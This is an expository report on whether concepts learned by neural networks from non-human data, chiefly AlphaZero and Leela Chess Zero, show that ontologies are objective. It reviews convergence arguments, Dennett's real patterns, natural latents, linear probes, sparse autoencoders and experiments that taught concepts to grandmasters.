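# Concepts learned from non-human data as a test of whether ontologies are objective

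## What the test is and how concepts are read from a network

An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and variables that a person, a science or a neural network uses to divide up a domain. Chess players sort positions by material, mobility and king safety. Biologists divide DNA into genes, the segments within genes and the sequence between genes. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such divisions belong to the domain itself or to the people who study it, and they have had few detailed non-human ontologies to compare with human ones. Some neural networks now become highly skilled in a domain without any human description of it, which gives researchers new ontologies to compare.

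Chess is a simple example. The rules define check and checkmate, but they don't mention king safety. Players use that term to describe how exposed the king is, given the pawns around it and the enemy pieces that can reach it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, using only the rules and games against itself. If its network contains something that corresponds to king safety, the concept did not come from human games or teachers, which is some reason to think that chess itself makes the concept worth having. If the network contains nothing like it, king safety may be a device that suits human players and their limits.

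Here, a concept is objective if the structure of the domain determines it, so that capable learners with different origins would tend to form it. A concept is learner-relative if it is useful or compact only for learners with a particular architecture, history or goal.

Networks that learn from human text or labelled photographs cannot settle which of the two a concept such as "king safety" or "dog" is. These networks do contain human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) mentions image classifiers whose neurons respond to recognisable things and language models that reproduce the grammatical structure of sentences. But people produced the data, and for the classifiers they also chose the categories. A network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats got that division from its labels, and nearly every noun in a text reflects a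 human division. The informative cases are therefore networks that learn from non-human data, meaning data whose content no human wrote, labelled or played, though humans may have chosen, collected or simulated it.

### The convergence argument

The reasoning from shared concepts to objective ones has three steps:

1. Learners with different origins and different data form the same concept of a domain.
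2. The best explanation of their agreement is some structure in the domain, since they have little else in common.
3. The concept is therefore objective.

Experiments can establish the first step, but the second is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the case against rival explanations.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-known version of the argument. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by listing the images each model places nearest to a given image, then measuring how much the lists from different models overlap. Models that did well on a broad range of visual tasks had more similar lists than weak models did. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the items it placed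 near each other matched those the vision models placed near each other. Huh and colleagues propose that all these networks are approaching one statistical model of reality, and they link this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

Few critics dispute that the representations agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, then asks what the models are aligning toward and how the details of each model bias the result. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the alignment but rejects the inference to an underlying Platonic reality as unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation. A simpler rival to the Platonic explanation is that the common cause could be human attention to certain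 things, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions.

The cases in this report matter because non-human data weakens that last explanation, though it does not remove the others. Two networks may still agree because they share an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the data equally well. AlphaZero's network, for example, has the same basic design as many image classifiers.

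### Real patterns and the choice of compressor

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a definition of "structure in the domain" in terms of compression. He considers small pictures, or frames, of ten rows of ninety dots, each dot black or white. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. He generated his frames by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots, then flipping some dots at random. Anyone who notices the alternation can instead send that rule and a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can think of it.

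Suppose, for illustration, that the rule takes 100 bits to state. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 things. A frame with nine flipped dots then takes 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 bits to describe, instead of 900.

If a quarter of the dots are flipped, as in two of Dennett's frames, the list of exceptions has 225 entries and the total is 100 + 225 × 10 = 2,350 bits, far more than the 900 bits needed to send every dot. Yet Dennett counts the bars in these frames as a real pattern, and they do qualify under a more efficient code. The sender and receiver can number every possible way of flipping 225 of the 900 dots and transmit only the number of the right one, which takes about 725 bits. Adding the rule brings the total to about 825 bits, which is less than 900.

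So whether a noisy pattern counts as real can depend on the code used to describe it. Dennett's definition requires only that some shorter description exist, and doesn't specify which codes are allowed. A code that gave one frame a one-letter name would compress that frame to almost nothing. Dennett answers that a code must be general. Names for all possible 900-dot frames would need 900 bits in the worst case, so naming frames saves nothing overall.

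Other philosophers, including Manolo Martínez, have reformulated the criterion using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. By a standard theorem, changing the programming language alters that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. This amount hardly matters for a large body of data, but it can exceed the whole 900 bits of a single small frame. A real learner also cannot search all programs, so what it finds in practice depends on its equipment. Dennett's example is a frame rewritten in hexadecimal digits, each of which stands for four dots. The frame's ten-dot pattern does not line up with the four-dot groups, so a human reader sees only noise.

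Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both make money, so both patterns are real, yet Jones and Brown disagree about which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise. Dennett thinks that sometimes no deeper fact settles such a disagreement and the choice is up to the observer. The philosopher of science James McAllister raised a related problem for other accounts of scientific data, which is that data contain many patterns and something must distinguish the few that are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. A pattern can therefore be real without being an objective concept, because capable learners won't necessarily all find it.

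The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection by Dennett, is more hopeful. If the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a source rather than one particular signal, there is a method for building the smallest model that predicts as well as the signal allows. When the review was written, nobody had proved that this model is unique.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth turned the hope for a privileged set of concepts into a prediction made up of three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. For instance, to predict what a distant gear in a gearbox will do, one needs the rotation angle of the near gear and can ignore the motions of its atoms. The second is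 that these summaries are the concepts humans use in everyday thought, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries. The first two claims are about the physical world and about people, so only observation can decide them. Wentworth hoped to prove parts of the third, and he proposed to test it by training different systems on the same environment and looking for the summaries inside them.

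The current mathematical version comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structure. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two with a hidden variable, or latent, which may be quite different for each agent. Both latents satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once the latent Λ is known, X₁ tells nothing more about X₂:

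P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, she can be certain that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob's latent must contain hers because it carries everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes her latent. The converse also holds, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice has a guarantee only if each of those determines hers. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from any one portion, and given the temperature, the molecular details of widely separated portions are independent. The theorems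 also hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately.

This is a better account of objectivity than compression alone because it specifies when different learners' concepts must overlap. But it has limits that affect the experiments. The agents must already agree in their predictions and in how they split the world into X₁ and X₂, and for many sets of variables no natural latent exists. Bob's latent may also hold much besides temperature, so although the theorem guarantees a translation, Bob may have no separate concept of temperature. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the programme, accordingly separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that the redundancy mathematics describes them. Many systems could learn similar abstractions even if the mathematics describes them badly.

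### Possible outcomes, and where human choices enter

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping regions. Their picture, with the machine's region divided once more, gives four possible outcomes for any one concept:

- The network has a concept that humans already use.
- The network has a machine-only concept, one of which humans have no established idea, and people can learn it.
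- The network has a machine-only concept and people cannot learn it.
- Humans use a concept that the network lacks.

The first outcome supports the convergence argument directly. A new concept that people can learn is evidence that the human ontology is incomplete, though perhaps not evidence against a common structure beneath the human and network ontologies. How much weight to give teachability, the degree to which a learner improves after seeing examples, is a separate question. A concept that nobody can learn may be relative to the learner, or it may be objective but too complicated for people. The absence of a human concept from the network is just as ambiguous. An observer with no interest in anything on the Earth's surface would have no use for the concept of a tree, but trees would still be real. An absence is also hard to establish, because a search may miss a concept that the network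 has.

Humans always influence "non-human" data, because they decide what to record or simulate and which parts of the record to use. A physics simulation contains the forces its programmer put in, and a sensor limits what any learner can extract. Huh and colleagues note, for example, that touch could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours. People also choose which species to include in a protein database, or how many positions to draw from each self-play game.

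The third way is easier to overlook because it comes after training, when someone reads the network. McGrath and colleagues examined a network that had trained without human games, but they gave it positions from an archive of human games and compared its activations with concepts that people had programmed, many of them taken from the chess engine Stockfish 8.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

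A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a given input, such as a chess position or a protein sequence. They aren't labeled, so a researcher needs a method for detecting whether they represent a concept such as king safety in chess.

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare to a thermometer that takes readings at many points without disturbing the system. The researcher first needs a function c(x) that gives the human concept's value for each input x, for example a king-safety score for each position. The probe then tries to predict that value from the activations z of one layer:

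g(z) = w · z + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes the result through a curve that squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the network alone. In the version that McGrath and colleagues use, the weights minimise

(g(z) − c(x))², averaged over the training inputs, + λ × Σ|wᵢ|

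where the second term favours probes that rely on few activations and λ sets how strongly. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Such a direction, when researchers take it to stand for one concept, is a concept vector.

Researchers score the probe on inputs that were not used to train it. A common measure is r², the share of the variation in the concept's values that the probe accounts for. An r² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

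A good probe score shows that a layer holds information in a form that a very simple classifier can use. A layer can keep, lose or rearrange information about the input, but it cannot add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes for the object's category had an error of 99% on the raw input and 31% by the last block, although the training did not require the intermediate layers to be readable in this way.

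A probe's score is evidence that a network has learned something only if it beats the scores from the raw input and from an untrained copy of the network. Alain and Bengio found that, for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, passing the images through untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

The main limitation of a probe is that it can only find what someone thought to look for. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in software, describes the targets of probes as characteristics "predefined and known in advance". Finding concepts that only machines have requires a method that starts from the activations.

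One might hope to read such concepts from single neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, work from a suspected cause: a layer may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. This is possible if only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which turns the activations x into a longer list of coefficients c, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them:

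c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, M and b are learned, and each f is a learned direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α × Σ|cᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many coefficients at once, so that most are zero for any given input. The parameter α controls the strength of this sparsity penalty. The directions f form a dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers describe it by the inputs that activate it. For one small language model with 512 activations per layer, a dictionary of twice that size has 1,024 features.

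The autoencoder finds features without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages that activated a feature, write a description, and use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the description "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which made it useless for predicting the feature's activity. A stronger check is to remove a feature from the network's activations and see how its output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the network's prediction of a following "s" fell more than any other prediction, as expected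 if the network used the feature to write possessives and contractions.

The experiments also have to check whether a network learns a concept consistently or only by chance in one training run. Each run starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds shows what varies when the data, architecture and goal stay the same. A concept that appears in only some runs is a poor candidate for an objective one, but appearing in every run is only weak evidence of objectivity, because the runs share an architecture and its inductive bias.

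## AlphaZero and the concepts of human chess

AlphaZero is a convenient first case because many of the chess concepts people have developed over centuries already exist as formulas. Programmers wrote these formulas into older chess engines, so a computer can score any position for king safety or mobility. McGrath and colleagues used them to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

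### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that estimates how the game will end. The search explores sequences of moves from that position. It uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches and returns most often to the moves that look best so far.

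The network begins with random weights and plays random games. The program then plays against itself, using the search to pick moves. For each position in those games, the network learns to predict how often the search tried each move and who won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. McGrath and colleagues continued this cycle for a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. Every 1,000 steps, the newest version of the network took over playing the games.

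The network's input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids that mark where each side's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king stand in the current position and the seven before it, along with a few facts such as which castling moves remain available. The input therefore already distinguishes the kinds of piece, but the network has to learn that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

Twenty layers follow. Each has 256 activations for every square, or 16,384 in all. Roughly speaking, a layer keeps the activations of the layer before and adds something to them:

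z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_d is the list of activations at layer d. The function f_d combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to detect that a bishop in one corner attacks a piece in the opposite corner. McGrath and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that this design has an inductive bias towards concepts tied to particular places on the board.

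### The search for human concepts

The concepts came from two places. Stockfish 8 rates a position by combining separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other properties, and McGrath and colleagues used each of these scores as a concept. They also programmed 116 more specific ones, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. A simple example is the bishop pair:

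c(z₀) = 1 if the player to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

To get positions, they chose 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicates. Each numerical concept had 100,000 positions for training its probe and 30,000 for testing it. Yes-or-no concepts needed equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so the rare ones had fewer training positions, but always at least 50,363.

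McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training. They charted when in training each concept becomes readable and in which layers. The charts include a probe on the raw input and a probe on the untrained network as baselines. They also replaced the concept with random labels, and the probes scored zero everywhere.

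### What the network shares with human players

For many concepts, the scores stay low throughout the network until about 32,000 training steps and then rise quickly. In the trained network, they rise through roughly the first ten layers and then level off. Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, is one of the more complex targets, yet from 64,000 steps onward McGrath and colleagues could predict it from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75. The raw input and the untrained network give low scores for such concepts, so training made the information readable. A second training run from another seed produced similar charts.

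Some of the concepts that the probes can detect concern possible next moves, such as whether the player to move could capture the opponent's queen or whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. The score for the mate threat keeps rising through the later layers, which suggests that the network looks ahead to some extent before the search begins.

A network may contain information that it does not use. To connect the concepts with AlphaZero's judgements, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's output v from human concepts alone:

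v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh maps the result into the range from −1 to 1. In one version, the c's were the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. After 128,000 steps these values were close to the conventional ones, which in most beginners' books are three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

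Piece value is probably the clearest match between human concepts and AlphaZero's in the study. The researchers decided to count pieces by type, but the rules of chess already divide pieces that way. The weights reflect how much each type of piece helps a player to win, not anyone's choice, and every strong player has to judge this somehow. Human players and AlphaZero arrived at similar values from separate experience, as one would expect if piece value is an objective concept.

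The broader Stockfish concepts became useful for predicting v at different times. Material and space had detectable weights by 2,000 steps. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps onward.

Kramnik reached a similar account by studying games between versions of the network from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier version's crude understanding of material. He thought the 64,000-step version's main advantage over the 32,000-step version was its grasp of king safety. His judgement supports the order in which the probes and weights show the concepts appearing. It's weaker evidence that the network divides chess into the same concepts as people do, because a grandmaster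 will naturally describe any game in human chess terms.

All of this evidence is correlational. A probe cannot distinguish a concept from something else that regularly accompanies it. The usual remedy is to change one thing and observe the effect, but McGrath and colleagues point out that chess concepts are hard to change separately. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

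### Where the match breaks down

The probes' ability to predict Stockfish's "threats" score rises during training and then falls as AlphaZero becomes stronger. If AlphaZero's concepts simply converged on human ones, we would expect a steady rise.

The score, however, reflects both which threats exist and how much each one matters. More specific threats, such as the chance to capture a queen, remain easy to read from the trained network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish 8, or that the information may be spread across too many activations for a sparse probe to recover. If the first explanation is right, AlphaZero shares the concept of a threat with human players, and the mismatch comes from Stockfish's formula for weighing threats. Stockfish 8 is also an imperfect stand-in for human understanding, since no grandmaster's assessment of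 a position matches its score exactly.

Some mismatches come from differences in how AlphaZero and Stockfish search. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches further during an exchange, so its scoring formula can ignore captures that the search will soon resolve. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. Whether a description of the position is good therefore depends partly on the search that will use it, and to that extent is relative to the learner.

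Several other concepts, which involve pawns, have low probe scores even at their peak, and a few stay near zero. This may be partly because the probes are penalized for using many activations, and a position usually has more pawns than other pieces. Probes can recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts the value of material for particular combinations of pieces, from early layers but not from the last one, and the score contributes almost nothing to predictions of v.

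To look for concepts beyond their list, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that needs no labels and approximates a layer's activations as sums of a small number of recurring patterns, or factors. They computed 36 factors for each of the 20 layers, 720 in total, and could interpret some of them. One factor in the third layer gives the number of opposing pieces that can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. A factor in the eighteenth layer seems to mark good squares to move to.

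McGrath and colleagues left most factors in the later layers unexplained. These factors may represent concepts that people lack, but the researchers also mention that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, or that the later layers may no longer correspond neatly to the squares of the board. The human concepts on their list mostly finish developing by about the tenth layer, so their method revealed the least about AlphaZero's ontology in the second half of the network.

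### Two histories of the opening

Human chess has a recorded history, so researchers can also compare the order in which AlphaZero and humans discovered things. If the game determines that order, AlphaZero's training might resemble five centuries of human play.

McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of games in which the i-th move was played, or the probability the network gives that move. An entropy of H bits represents as much variety as 2^H equally likely moves. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gives them about the same probability, so its entropy starts at 4.32 bits.

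| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, over a million training steps | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.86 bits (about 7 moves) |
| Human games, from 1400–1800 to the late twentieth century | 0.33 bits (about 1.3 moves) | 1.87 bits (about 3.7 moves) |

AlphaZero began with every possible first move and discarded most of them, while human players began with an overwhelming preference for 1.e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares, and gradually added alternatives. So AlphaZero did not repeat human history, although the difference in variety between its first moves and those of human players was smaller at the end than at the start.

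The human and AlphaZero figures can be compared only roughly. The earliest human figure comes from just 135 recorded games, mostly of fairly expert play, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a complete beginner. AlphaZero's training also adds random noise to encourage exploration, which keeps some probability on poor moves.

AlphaZero settled on many of the same opening moves as humans, though it reached them by a different route. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the network's total probability for four standard replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. This rise came soon after the network had learned the approximate value of material.

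Separate training runs can also disagree with each other. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening that human players have studied heavily, White's third move places a bishop on b5. Black's main replies are 3…Nf6, known as the Berlin defence, and the more traditional 3…a6. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four seeds and recorded the probability that each finished network gave to these replies:

| Training run | 3…Nf6 | 3…a6 |
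|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly favours one reply, and the runs divide evenly between the two. Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many now think the two replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues take the split between runs as support for this view. If neither move is better, self-play need not settle on the same one every time.

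The split shows that one network's preferences are a poor guide to what chess requires. The four networks may still have the same concepts, since two grandmasters can agree about king safety, material and mobility but choose different defences.

### Does deeper processing become alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make a much stronger claim of mismatch between human and AI concepts. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network reads a written description of the board as a sequence of tokens. They argue that its early layers represent chess much as people do, while its later layers drift towards "alien representations".

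According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), this network learned by imitating the evaluations of Stockfish, a human-designed program, rather than by self-play. If its training positions came from human games, humans influenced its inputs as well. Finding human concepts in this network is therefore weaker evidence that they are objective than finding them in AlphaZero.

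Lomasov and colleagues looked for six concepts, including knight outposts, centre control and open files and diagonals, using labelled positions from a collection of 1,500. They tried three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. In the early layers, the best probes identified the concepts with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%. Guessing would achieve 50% with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

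The high scores in early layers may owe little to what the network has learned. Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw input or an untrained network, and they describe the early layers as close to the raw board encoding. A probe at layer 2 may therefore be detecting an advanced pawn or an open file from the arrangement of pieces. In AlphaZero, by contrast, many concepts were hard to read from the input and became easier to read over several layers.

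The later decline also has a simpler explanation than non-human concepts. The network's final task is to evaluate a move, and it can discard its description of the position after using it. Two of the three probes read only the activations for the token that represents the move. By layer 15 that token may contain little besides the information needed to judge the move, while information about the board could remain at other tokens. The third probe reads all the tokens, and its accuracy fell too, but its best scores on standard chess were only between 57% and 67%, so it is a weak test of whether the information is gone.

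Results from another chess network support this explanation. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) trained probes to read the moves that a network predicts later in a sequence. Their accuracy increased through most of the layers and then dropped sharply at the last one. Cruz attributes this drop to the output stage depending mainly on the next move and little on later ones. The probes lost accuracy even though they were reading the network's own look-ahead, so a late drop in a probe's score doesn't show that a network represents chess in terms foreign to the concept.

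Lomasov and colleagues' other main evidence comes from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back rank. The rules of movement and most strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings become useless. Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions, and Lomasov and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns.

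They describe the loss as 10–20%, but the drops in their results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four of the 18 combinations of concept and probe lose 10 points or more. One probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, while another fell only from 70.6% to 69.2% for centre control.

Even these losses could come from the probes. A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones in its training set, including features that only happen to accompany the concept in standard chess. If knight outposts usually appear alongside certain pawn formations, a probe may rely on the pawns and fail in Chess960, although the network's own representation of an outpost is unchanged. Training probes only on Chess960 should reduce this problem, but it lowered accuracy further for several concepts. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions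 are inherently harder for the network, but those probes were also trained on only 240 positions.

The network itself plays much worse at Chess960, closer to amateur level, so some of what it learned is tied to ordinary starting positions. This casts doubt on how general its concepts are, but a concept isn't alien to humans just because it works only in familiar positions.

### Look-ahead and tactics in Leela Chess Zero

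Leela Chess Zero is better for studying what happens in the later layers. It is trained by self-play, as AlphaZero was, and its network and code are openly available. Recent versions are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a token, so studying them can also show whether AlphaZero's similarity to human players depends on its architecture.

Sandmann and colleagues applied a technique called the logit lens to one Leela network. They fed each intermediate layer's activations directly into the output stage to see which move the network would have chosen if processing had stopped there. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from greedy captures in the early layers to checks in the middle ones, and then to the correct knight sacrifice at the end. These are recognisable chess heuristics of increasing sophistication.

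The full network was much stronger than its intermediate layers, but sometimes an intermediate layer found the solution to a puzzle and the final output rejected it. Sacrifices featured in 57% of these "forgotten" puzzles and in only 26% of the solved ones, and the replacement was often a quieter move. To describe the change, Sandmann and colleagues returned to the Stockfish 8 concepts. For each layer ℓ they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change a concept c on average:

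Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, s is the current position, and s′ is the position after the move. Later layers put more emphasis on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether this emphasis caused the mistakes by changing the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduced the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of a held-out set of forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the altered network failed some that the original had solved. Changing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

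This is causal evidence, which the AlphaZero probes could not provide. The late layers of this network follow a preference that people can describe in terms of king safety and threats, and changing that preference alters the network's moves in the expected way. The Stockfish formulas are only proxies, as Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge, and the network probably encodes features that do not match them neatly.

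In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for tactical ideas without specifying them in advance. They trained variants of sparse autoencoders to reproduce the computations of each part of the network with only a few features active at a time. They interpreted the features from the squares where each was most active, then wrote explicit rules to check their interpretations. One feature is active on enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. The rule held 97% of the time when this feature was active, and the feature was active in 87% of the cases the rule covers. For a feature that marks squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, the figures were 67% and only 10%, so it may represent a narrower idea than the human label suggests.

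Three chess players also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently features responded to one recognisable thing. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual neurons. These ratings and rules show that many human tactical ideas emerge without labels. They don't establish what proportion of the network's features are human-like, because the features with rules were chosen from the interpretable ones.

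In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook, and it was correctly inactive on h7. When they artificially activated it there, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. A human player would likewise reason that the queen's capture no longer works if a rook defends the square.

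The network appears to use these ideas in a less human way. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, only about 7% of the combined set appeared in both lists. The network seems to compute its candidate moves in parallel through largely separate features, whereas human players usually examine them one after another.

Cruz found a similar mixture in the way Leela looks ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues had found that the network represents the third move of a puzzle's solution, counting both sides' moves, while it is choosing the first. Cruz extended this finding to the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The network also represents alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the activations on squares important to one line, the network often switched to the other.

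Both findings resemble the way a strong player calculates. But in the same interventions, the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. A human player would normally treat the reply as a separate step in the calculation. Probes could still detect the replies, so the network may handle them indirectly.

The Leela studies make it hard to argue that strong chess networks use only alien concepts, but Lin and colleagues could not interpret every feature. They cannot yet tell whether the remaining features reflect errors in their method, unfamiliar chess ideas or the limits of what people can recognise on a board. Schut and colleagues addressed that uncertainty by extracting unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and trying to teach them to grandmasters.

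## New chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that nobody had labelled and discarded those that failed tests of usefulness and novelty. They then used puzzles to teach some of the remaining concepts to four of the world's strongest players. They first described this work in a 2023 preprint. The final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the players' raw scores.

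### What counts as a machine-only concept

The study starts from two overlapping sets, human knowledge (H), which includes concepts and the abilities that depend on them, and machine knowledge (M). The overlap, M ∩ H, contains shared concepts such as the value of a queen, and M − H is the machine knowledge that humans lack. Schut and colleagues argue that most research on interpreting networks stays within the overlap, and they set out to explore M − H. Their standard example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

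A program may outplay people because it calculates more, because it reasons in new ways with familiar knowledge, or because it has knowledge they lack. Schut and colleagues set calculation aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas can so qualify for M − H, the knowledge that machines have and humans don't, which is a looser standard than many readers would expect from the phrase "new concept".

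Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. To test whether something is a concept, the researchers try to teach it to another agent and check whether that agent gets better at new examples of the task. Concepts are therefore teachable by definition, so if AlphaZero relies on something that no other agent could learn, the study would not count it as a concept.

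Schut and colleagues also distinguish static concepts, which are present in a single state, from dynamic ones, which appear only over a sequence of states. In driving, being on a motorway is static and accelerating is dynamic. In chess, they looked for dynamic concepts, which would motivate a plan lasting several moves.

### Searching for concept vectors

The raw material is the lines of play that AlphaZero's search explores before it settles on one. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept accounts for the difference between the chosen line and a rejected one. The chosen line might give White's pieces more freedom to move, for instance. They then look for a concept vector v, in the activations of one layer, that fits this assumption:

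minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The product v · z measures how strongly a position expresses the concept.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, and their values were (2, 5, 1) one move into the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) one move into the rejected line. The vector (0, 1, 0) uses only the middle activation and gives 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the rejected one, so it satisfies the condition. The vector (0, 2, 0.5) also satisfies it, with 10.5 against 8, but its weights have a larger sum and it uses an unnecessary activation.

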